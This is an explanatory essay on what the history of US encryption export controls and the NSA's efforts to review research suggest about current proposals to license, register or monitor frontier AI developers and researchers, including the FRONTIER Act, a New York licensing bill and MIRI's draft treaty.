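# Licensing and Monitoring AI Developers: What the History of Encryption Controls Shows

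## What did the United States restrict in the cryptography wars, and how?

The cryptography wars were disputes in the United States, from the mid-1970s to 2000, over who could study, publish, sell and export strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, wanted to keep strong encryption scarce. University researchers, banks, software companies and privacy advocates wanted it in everyday use. No federal law limited the encryption that Americans could buy or use within the country. The government relied mainly on export law, which also covered much domestic research and publishing. Current proposals to license or monitor developers of advanced AI use several of the same legal tools.

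### Encryption, keys and key length

Encryption uses an algorithm, a fixed mathematical procedure, to make a readable message unreadable. The algorithm combines the message with a key, a number that the sender and the receiver keep secret. The algorithm can be public because the secrecy depends on the key. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the algorithm has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable, which is called a brute-force attack.

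Engineers measure a key's length in bits (binary digits), and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so trying every key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long. A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer than a 56-bit key, so trying every key takes about 4.7 billion trillion times as long as it does for 56 bits.

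Crowell (1997), in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell, Deputy Director, National Security Agency*, converted these ratios into code-breaking times for a House subcommittee. A Berkeley student had just broken a 40-bit message with 250 workstations, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour. Crowell calculated how long the same machines would take, on average, to break messages with longer keys.

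| Key length | Possible keys | Average search with 250 workstations |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 5.5 hours |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | 41 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 13 trillion times the age of the universe |

Others had broken 40-bit messages before. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study for the Defense Department, reports that a French researcher broke one in 1995 with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. By then a 40-bit key gave little protection against anyone who tried to break it. By Crowell's figures, breaking a 56-bit key would have occupied about 10,000 workstations for a year, which was expensive but conceivable for a government. A 128-bit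 key could not be broken by brute force.

Long keys were of limited use while people had trouble exchanging them. Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient needed to share a secret key in advance, and couriers often carried it by hand. The number of keys also grows much faster than the number of people. If 1,000 people all want to write to each other privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair.

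In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this problem, called public-key cryptography. Each user has two mathematically related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Strangers could now communicate securely without couriers or the sort of distribution network that armies and foreign ministries maintained. As Crowell pointed out, someone still has to vouch that a public key belongs to the person named on it, so trusted institutions were still needed. The method came from researchers who published openly, in a field where the most advanced techniques had until then been classified.

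### Why the NSA wanted encryption scarce

The NSA has two missions that conflict over encryption. It secures American information, which calls for good encryption, and it intercepts foreign communications (signals intelligence), which is easier when the targets use weak encryption or none. The second mission had more influence on export policy. In a court declaration, Crowell argued that the spread of cryptographic products would help foreign targets keep vital information from the United States.

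After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council's committee described two purposes behind the export controls. The first was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their access, and the controls were meant to postpone that loss. The second was to let the government monitor and influence the commercial development of encryption. Companies had to show the government any product they wanted to export, so officials learned in detail what was coming to market.

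The concern was how widely strong encryption would spread abroad. Nobody in this debate thought export rules could keep it from other major powers, which made their own. The committee observed that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat, but 20 million copies might. This is why officials worried so much about encryption inside popular software, where it would work without users having to think about it.

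Banks had the easiest case for wider use of encryption because they were moving money electronically, and even the national security authorities agreed that the world's financial system deserved strong protection. Software companies made about half their sales abroad and wanted to sell one product everywhere. Writing a second, weaker version cost relatively little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more. Many companies therefore built to the exportable standard, so American customers got the weaker encryption too. Netscape, for example, sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada, but far more Americans used the version it offered over the Internet, which had to stay at export strength.

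Privacy advocates wanted ordinary people to be able to write to each other without the government or anyone else reading their messages. In a memorandum printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton (1996) partly accepted this aim, acknowledging the growing use of encryption for legitimate privacy but insisting that exports still needed control.

### Licensing under the State Department

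For most of the period, American law treated encryption as a weapon. The Arms Export Control Act allows the president to designate "defense articles", which the State Department lists on the US Munitions List and regulates under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The version of the list at issue in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996) included tanks, radar and body armor, along with cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Because this wording defined software by what it could do, it covered civilian programs as well as military ones.

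A company or individual dealing in encryption faced several steps.

The first was registration, which required people to identify themselves to the government but not to get its approval. Makers of cryptographic software had to register with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls even if they never meant to export anything. The stated reason was to let the government know who was making and exporting such goods.

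An exporter unsure whether the rules covered an item could ask the State Department for a ruling, which the regulations called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The NSA made the technical judgment, and the U.S. Department of State's *Defendants' Statement of Material Facts* named it as the agency with the expertise to decide whether cryptographic devices and software fell within the category. A favorable ruling moved the item to the Commerce Department's list, which made it much easier to export.

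Philip Karn, a software engineer, tested this procedure in 1994. On February 12 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption programs printed in the back. The department answered on March 2 that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. On March 9 Karn asked about a diskette holding the same programs, and in May the department ruled that the diskette was a defense article. Karn appealed twice within the department and lost both times, the second on June 13, 1995, fifteen months after he asked about the diskette.

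The government explained that someone working from the book had to type or scan the code and then find the errors, including one misprint in the book itself, while the diskette was ready to use. Judge Richey held that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the list, but that constitutional claims could go ahead.

An exporter whose product stayed on the Munitions List then needed a license, meaning government permission, before exporting it. The State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse on grounds as general as the national interest. Sometimes the reasons were classified, and officials could not lawfully give them to an applicant who lacked a security clearance. The NSA advised on national security but did not decide alone. In one case the State Department held up a US bank's export of encryption to its own branch in China because of China's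 human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

The NSA and vendors disagreed about how long approval took. The NSA counted from the day a formal application arrived and said decisions took a few weeks, while vendors included the months of earlier discussion in which they learned what changes would make a product acceptable. These discussions also make the approval figures hard to use. Officials told the National Research Council's committee that they approved nearly all applications, but vendors replied that they did not submit products they expected to fail based on the preliminary talks.

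A licensed exporter also had to write the permitted uses into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them against the foreign buyer.

Several exemptions loosened the controls. Products that only verified identity or detected tampering moved to the Commerce list, as did products of any strength made solely for banking. From 1992, mass-market software could also move there if it used one of two approved algorithms with a 40-bit key. To check that a company had built the algorithm correctly, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, then compared its encrypted result with the correct one. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

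The ITAR also covered "technical data", which could include an algorithm described in ordinary prose. Guidance from 1980 exempted basic theoretical research and required no approval for publication within the United States, but it did require approval for disclosing applied cryptographic information to a foreigner at a professional meeting. Academics could not easily tell whether they could legally teach a cryptography course with foreign graduate students in the room. The government rarely enforced these provisions, but they were so vague that people could break them without knowing it.

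### The move to the Commerce Department

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton issued an executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, that moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce took over on December 30 with an interim rule in the Federal Register (1996). The department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

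*Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the new system. Exporters still needed a license for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applied. Mass-market software could qualify for an exception after a single review. So could products with keys of up to 56 bits, if the company committed to developing "key recovery", which lets a third party supply the key to authorized investigators. The Commerce Department reviewed all other applications case by case with other agencies, and had to resolve each one or send it to the president within 90 days. In a White House letter, Clinton reported that he had also amended an earlier executive order on export licensing so that the Justice Department could also review encryption applications.

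This regime was looser only in some respects. The Commerce rules ordinarily exempt published information and consider whether foreigners can get the same product elsewhere, but Clinton ordered that neither allowance apply to encryption software. Posting an encryption program on the Internet counted as an export unless the person took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. The rules controlled source code on a disk but still exempted the same code in a printed book, a distinction the court called "intriguing if somewhat baffling".

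Accounts differ on whether the move to the Commerce system let exporters seek judicial review. The National Research Council, writing a few months before the transfer, listed judicial review as an advantage of that system. The *Bernstein* court read the regulations as not allowing it, and Judge Richey had already read the underlying statute the same way. The court opinions are the better guide because they rest on the text of the statute and the rules.

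### A short timeline, 1975 to 2000

The National Research Council's history of the policy supplies many of the dates before 1996.

- **1975:** The National Bureau of Standards proposes the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit algorithm based on IBM's work, and adopts it in 1977.
- **1976:** Diffie and Hellman publish public-key cryptography.
- **Late 1970s:** An NSA employee warns an engineering society that a conference talk may break export law, and a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application draws a temporary secrecy order.
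- **1980:** The NSA begins a voluntary review of cryptography papers before publication.
- **1991:** Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) appears on the Internet; a criminal investigation follows and ends in January 1996 without charges.
- **1992:** The government and the Software Publishers Association agree on easier exports for 40-bit products.
- **1993:** The White House announces the Clipper chip, encryption hardware whose keys the authorities could recover for wiretaps.
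- **1995:** Karn and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wants to publish an encryption program, sue the State Department.
- **1996:** Karn loses in March, Clinton transfers encryption to the Commerce Department in November, and in December Bernstein wins a ruling against the ITAR licensing of encryption software.
- **1998:** The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement, extend it to strong encryption, as Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) recount in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*.
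- **2000:** The Commerce Department lifts most of the remaining restrictions in January, and in October eases exports to the European Union and eight other countries in a further rule in the Federal Register (2000).

### The AI terms, and five kinds of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers train such a model by having computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Training compute is the total calculation used in training, usually counted in arithmetic operations.

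AI rules can use training compute the way the encryption rules used key length, to separate controlled products from uncontrolled ones. Training compute is the less direct measure, because it is an input to a model and only roughly indicates what the model can do, whereas key length determines how long a brute-force search takes.

In public debate, "licensing" often refers to several kinds of control that require different things of a developer. The history of encryption controls provides much more evidence about some of these than others.

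| Instrument | What it involves | Nearest case in the encryption record |
|---|---|---|
| License | A person needs government permission before acting, for example before exporting, training or releasing | Export licenses under the ITAR and the EAR |
| Registration | A person reports who they are and what they do, and needs no approval | Makers of cryptographic software registering with the State Department |
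| Prepublication review | A researcher shows work to an agency before publishing, by request or by duty, so that it can object | The NSA's voluntary review from 1980 |
| Clearance or vetting | The government or an employer investigates a person before granting access to sensitive work or information | Classified reasons for refusing a license, closed to applicants without a clearance |
| Surveillance | The government or an employer watches a person's work, communications or contacts | The criminal investigation of Zimmermann, which was a response to one release and not standing surveillance |

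Export licensing let the government control sales and also gave the NSA a regular look at unreleased products. Companies that needed further approvals were wary of criticizing the system, and some spoke to the National Research Council's committee only in confidence.

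## Who proposes to license, register or monitor people who build AI?

Proposals to control AI development apply to models, to the companies that train them, or to the people who do the work. Most cover only models and companies. They would require a developer to get approval for a large training run, for example, or to hire outside auditors, but would place no requirements on individual engineers. A few also cover individuals. A New York bill would license them as well as companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work, has drafted a treaty under which governments would ban some research and keep track of researchers.

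### Licenses for models and companies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known early call for licensing in 2023, when he asked Congress for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar request, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) by Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. Also in 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licenses for advanced models in a bipartisan framework.

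Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, made a detailed case for licensing in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). He argued that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that liability, which applies only after the harm, would come too late. Rules covering only a model's release would also miss risks during training, since another country could steal the model from a poorly secured computing cluster before its developer applied to release it. Smith therefore considered licenses at three stages: hardware, training and deployment. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for its data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

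ControlAI, an advocacy group, proposes a similar system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, with three kinds of license:

- **Training license:** for developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. They would have to submit a plan for managing its risks, including how they would shut it down.
- **Compute license:** for cloud providers and data centers that can run more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
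- **Application license:** for developers building a product on a licensed model. They would have to declare its purpose and sector, with automatic approval for anything substantially similar to an existing licensed product.

A data center at the compute threshold would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. The compute license would therefore cover many sites too small to train a frontier model in any useful time. ControlAI also wants outright bans that apply even below the thresholds, including on AI systems that improve other AI systems and on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. An independent commission, possibly funded by fees from the companies, would issue the licenses and enforce the bans.

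The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would also create licenses, but for auditors. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times ControlAI's training threshold. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also be assessed by an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department.

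The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but the bill does not authorize it to lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law.

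Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants a stricter rule. In its August 2026 memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) pointed out that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. Under the act, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton would add a mandatory review before every frontier release. Either licensed auditors or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, could carry it out.

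The case for mandatory review is that companies can withdraw from the present voluntary system at any time. CAISI also has a budget of only $15 million, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year. Without a settled process, the government makes decisions case by case, as when it used an export order in June 2026 to suspend access to an Anthropic model. Sexton acknowledges that review has drawbacks. Companies release models every few months, while agencies can take years to act, and a president could use the power to block releases for political reasons. Private auditors paid by the companies they examine may approve models without real scrutiny. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* similarly warns that drug-style approval rules would fit frontier AI poorly if a government simply copied them.

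None of these proposals would require an engineer to hold a license, but they could lead companies to vet and monitor their staff. Smith's suggested license conditions include controls on access to the model and programs to detect insiders who might leak or steal it. ControlAI would let the regulator set standards for insider threats. A company would probably meet such requirements by checking employees' backgrounds and watching what they do on its systems.

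### Would licensing work?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that licensing would fail and do harm. They say malicious developers would not apply for a license, so a government would have to find them by monitoring data centers. That works only while training takes a lot of computing power, and training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models in mid-2023, took two months to train on 384 chips, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. As costs fall, officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller users to control models of a given capability. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most.

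They also expected it to leave fewer companies making advanced models. If thousands of applications rely on one model, a security flaw in that model exposes all of them. If employers use the same model to screen applicants, someone it rejects may be turned away everywhere. A handful of companies would also have more influence over what people can say to chatbots and over AI policy.

A rule can be unenforceable and still stifle competition if law-abiding companies obey it and others do not. A more useful reply than calling critics inconsistent is that governments can aim licensing at the newest models. Matching last year's model gets cheaper, but a company spending $10 billion on AI is easy to find. This approach works only while a dangerous capability remains expensive. Once small groups can afford it, they fall below the licensing thresholds, and the capability is just as dangerous in their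 hands. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few years is therefore still a serious limit, although that time could be valuable if developers and governments used it to prepare.

Wheeler's objections to licensing come from running the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. He wrote for Brookings that broadcasters gradually turned licenses meant to serve the public into protection for their own businesses. People also broadcast without a license. The FCC closed one pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expects freely available models to make "pirate AI" just as practical. He would set standards of behavior for all AI providers, licensed or not, and create an agency to enforce them.

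The comparison with radio is weaker on competition. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a radio license has to exclude other people. An AI agency could license every developer that met its standards. Any exclusion would come from the cost of qualifying, which depends on how demanding the rules are. Smith, who favors considering licenses, accepts that overly complex rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. In a law review article on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, Ho and coauthors (2024) caution more generally that lawyers sometimes propose rules that are technically impossible, and computer scientists propose technical solutions that may be illegal.

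### New York's bill to license individuals

At least one state bill would apply directly to individuals. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025) would bar any "person", defined to include individuals, from operating a "high-risk" AI system in the state without a license. For autonomous weapons, a person would need a license before starting development. Developers would fulfill the bill's duty to register by applying for a license, which the state could refuse.

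The definition of high risk is broad, including systems that significantly influence healthcare, drive vehicles, affect credit scores, profile people for advertising or assist government decisions. It has no minimum for computing power, revenue or number of users. One person running a small medical chatbot could need a license, while someone running a much larger model with no high-risk use might not.

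The licensing official, New York's secretary of state, could turn down an applicant after judging the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant or anyone associated with the applicant. This resembles the character review that lawyers undergo before admission to practice. A licensed operator would also have to:

- set up an ethics and risk board of at least five people from outside its own organization;
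- report every year on all possible uses of the system, including unlikely ones;
- keep logs of its operation for ten years;
- get permission before changing how the system makes decisions or adding new functions.

Under the bill, an employee who willfully let a high-risk system's source code spread beyond control, without the secretary's written permission, would commit a felony, and one who did so negligently would commit a misdemeanor. The penalties would be higher for certain systems, including those that influence financial markets. The provision refers to source code, so it is unclear how it would apply to model weights. If code is already public, the bill treats the platform hosting it as the operator.

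The sponsors want to act early because no state can retrieve code after it has spread to other countries. This is a reasonable concern about an open release of a dangerous system. It is a much weaker reason to license everyone who runs software in healthcare or finance, where most of the possible harms are local and existing law already covers many of them.

LegiList's *A 3356* shows the bill still in the Assembly's science and technology committee, with its latest action on January 7, 2026. New York has adopted a different law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. National Law Review's *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Privacy Legislation in New York State* (2026) describes it as a framework aimed specifically at the most advanced AI systems.

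### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan for controlling researchers is a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The team believes that superintelligence could otherwise cause human extinction and that a halt might need to last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the treaty.

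The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which ControlAI would start to require a license. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

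Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that limits on computing power cannot hold without limits on research, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. They use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, so the most tightly restricted training would no longer need any approval. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it reduced the requirement by an estimated factor of 7.2. Kapoor and Narayanan see the falling requirements as a reason not to attempt licensing.

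Article VIII covers research. An international body would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Restricted topics include better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training it across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the international body review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. These duties fall on governments, which would need national laws to apply them to universities and individuals.

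**Article IX** covers the people. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the restricted topics and penalizes those who break the rules. To check that other countries were complying, the coalition could:

- interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who work in nearby fields;
- monitor these researchers' employment;
- place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations, including former AI laboratories.

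Much of this monitoring would apply to people who had done nothing wrong. Someone who left AI research when the treaty took effect could still face interviews and employment checks because of work that was legal when they did it.

A stricter version of MIRI's ideas appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under *Article IX* of the website version, governments could track researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", whereas the paper mentions only employment. *Article VIII* restricts any research into AI approaches other than machine learning, and into training methods designed for ordinary consumer hardware. The paper restricts only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and it exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis. In both versions the international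 body could change the categories later, so researchers could not be sure that a permitted project would stay permitted.

Neither version specifies criminal sentences. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets as a precedent, and suggest in a footnote that governments consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. They also propose support for displaced AI researchers, similar to the international center that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work after the Cold War so that they would not sell their skills. People who report violations would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum.

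Whether governments could monitor enough researchers depends on which researchers matter. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors listed in six major model announcements and papers. Allowing for companies that do not publish such lists, they estimated that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project. The team concedes that a few people trying a different approach on ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

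Critics worry that a system for tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments. MIRI's team accepts that officials could abuse it, but argues that the present course is worse because superintelligence might give between one and ten people control of an immensely powerful technology. The team suggests safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. How persuasive this is depends largely on how likely one thinks superintelligence is. Monitoring a few thousand people could be the smaller danger if superintelligence is near and would concentrate power in this way, but if it is distant, governments would gain lasting powers over scientists for little protection. The team acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

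The draft cites American encryption controls as a precedent. According to Scher and colleagues, the ITAR prevented broader private development and use of cryptography until 1996. This overstates the rules' reach, because they never limited domestic use, and export licensing continued after 1996. The rules are a precedent for licensing exports and some disclosures of research, but not for banning a field of research or monitoring everyone who has worked in it.

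### Classified research and limits on teaching

Governments could also restrict AI research by making it secret. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a system in which federal agencies could classify AI research, even if a private company or university did it without government help. The system is based on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it. Researchers could publish sensitive findings only after the government declassified them. Mark and Scher combine this with a requirement for government approval to train and release powerful models.

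The two authors argue that controls on models do not stop ideas from spreading. A company might follow every licensing rule and then publish a method that helps a hostile group train its own model. Classification would block that route. They call both policies sound but say they do not specifically endorse prioritizing them, and they expect classification in particular to face serious constitutional challenges. Aaron Scher is also a lead author of the MIRI treaty, so these two proposals are not evidence that separate groups reached the same idea.

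Classification could expose researchers who published anyway to criminal penalties, unlike the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers. It would also harm safety, because researchers outside government and the major companies could no longer read the work and look for mistakes.

In online discussions, some supporters of an AI halt have called for tighter limits that would allow only people with security clearances to learn advanced AI techniques, and would restrict teaching and publishing about new learning algorithms. They argue that AI advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries, as Google did with the transformer, so stopping the exchange would slow the field. Opponents answer that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, and that American secrecy would encourage other governments to spend more on AI. It would also leave any dangerous algorithm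 in the hands of the governments that kept it secret.

### Bostrom's argument for pervasive monitoring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored a much broader kind of surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most inventions are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

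One of Bostrom's examples is a technology that lets a small group cause mass destruction with easily available materials. Among billions of people, a few would probably use it. Punishing them afterward would not undo the damage, and banning such common materials would be impractical. The remaining option would be to detect and stop almost every attempt in advance. Bostrom illustrated this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious.

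Bostrom was describing what might be necessary if such a technology appeared, not recommending that governments build the system now, and he discussed the danger that a despotic government would misuse it. His argument covers far more than AI. It would become relevant to AI developers if someone found a way to train a catastrophically dangerous system on a home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They argue for restricting a relatively small number of researchers partly because this could prevent the discoveries that would make such monitoring seem necessary.

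### What the proposals would demand of three people

Suppose three people live in New York:

- An **engineer** trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations at a company that meets the FRONTIER Act's definition of a very large developer.
- A **professor** discovers a way to train general-purpose models with a third of the usual computing power, and tests it on eight H100 chips for a week.
- A **hobbyist** rents one H100 for a day to fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further, so that it can suggest treatments for diabetes.

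At the chip speed that MIRI's team assumes, the professor's test takes about 5 × 10²¹ operations and the hobbyist's project about 9 × 10¹⁹. Both are below every training threshold described above.

| Proposal | Engineer | Professor | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licenses | Employer needs a training license, and its data center a compute license | No training license; the university may need a compute license | May need an application license |
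| FRONTIER Act | Employer must publish a risk plan and undergo audits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Third Way's vetting | Employer must pass a review before releasing a model | Nothing | Nothing directly, but an open-weight model that fails review would not be available |
| New York bill | Employer needs a license for high-risk uses; engineer could commit a felony by letting code spread | Probably nothing unless someone puts the method to a high-risk use | May need a personal license |
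| Classified research | May publish sensitive work only after declassification | May have to keep the method secret | Nothing directly |
| MIRI's treaty | Must stop; may face interviews and employment checks | May have to stop and keep the method secret | May continue |
| Bostrom's scenario | Constant monitoring | Constant monitoring | Constant monitoring |

The federal bill would not cover the professor, whose test uses about one twenty-thousandth of the computing power in the bill's definition of a frontier model. But the professor's method could let every large company train a much more capable model on its existing chips. ControlAI's plan would affect the professor only if the university's data center exceeded 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly 100 H100s in practice.

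MIRI's treaty is the proposal most concerned with this kind of discovery. The version in the paper would restrict methods that "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed for superintelligence. A threefold saving equals about one year of ordinary progress, so officials could argue over whether it qualifies. The website version would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of frontier development. If the international body banned the method, the professor could not continue working on it, publish it or teach it to students. The treaty would provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

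Under the two licensing plans, the hobbyist could face more personal paperwork than the professor. ControlAI's proposal sets no minimum size for its application license, so even a one-day project built on a licensed model could require one, though approval might be automatic. The New York bill treats a system that suggests medical treatment as high-risk. If the hobbyist offered one as a private online service, the state could demand a character review, a five-member ethics board and ten years of logs. If the hobbyist published the code instead, the hosting platform would count as the operator and take on those duties.

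Most of the proposals would mean more audits, security checks and waiting before a release for the engineer. The treaty would end the engineer's job, because the company's training runs are at least 100 times the permitted maximum. The engineer could move to permitted work, such as medical AI, but governments could keep checking where former frontier researchers worked.

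## What happened when the NSA asked to see research before publication?

Between 1975 and 1985 the NSA tried several ways to limit what university researchers published about cryptography. It reviewed their grant applications, obtained secrecy orders on their inventions, and finally asked them to voluntarily send it their papers before publication. Researchers had strong reasons to publish, and the agency had little legal power to stop them.

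### The dispute over research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for university research, was funding some cryptography by the mid-1970s. In June 1975 a researcher who had an NSF grant and worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could lawfully fund such work. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while the foundation's lawyers checked. Six days later they replied that they could find no law giving the NSA this exclusive authority, and that the NSA's legal office knew of none either.

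In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten did not accept this, but agreed to send the NSA any cryptography proposals for technical review. He would not accept secret reviews, in which the NSA advised against a grant without saying why. One of the visitors then wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to consider "the security implications" of its grants, and Weingarten's superior noted in a memo that he had not agreed to this. The House Committee on Government Operations reproduced these exchanges in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) and found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claims.

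The NSF could still fund a cryptology project over the NSA's objection. Kenneth Pierce's law journal note *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984) therefore goes too far in arguing that the NSA had gained control of NSF funding for cryptology. The NSA's reviewers could also miss important work. They approved a grant to Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used it to help develop RSA, a practical public-key system. According to an internal NSA account quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford Magazine*, the proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat.

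The two agencies clashed again in August 1980, when the NSF told Leonard Adleman, another inventor of RSA, that it would not fund part of his proposal. The next day the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, telephoned Adleman and offered to fund it instead. Adleman did not want the money because he feared the NSA might classify his results.

The NSF approved the grant in December on a new condition that Adleman report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated a different version before Rivest received a grant in September 1981. The condition was stricter than the review the NSA later asked researchers to accept, because anyone who took the money had to comply.

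### Joseph Meyer's letter

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from J. A. Meyer, warning that the society and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules with their cryptography articles and a coming symposium at Cornell University. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative. Inman became the agency's director on the day Meyer wrote the letter.

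Martin Hellman, whose Stanford group was due to present at Cornell, asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In a memo, Hellman argued that businesses now needed encryption to protect their computers, so weak commercial encryption was a threat to national security. To avoid trouble, he had earlier asked NSA staff which research topics to stay away from, but they would not tell him.

Three days before the symposium, Schwartz advised that Hellman and his students could lawfully publish. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls Schwartz saying that applying the arms rules to this research would be unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle the matter. Stanford would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted him, but he would have to pay any fine and serve any prison sentence himself.

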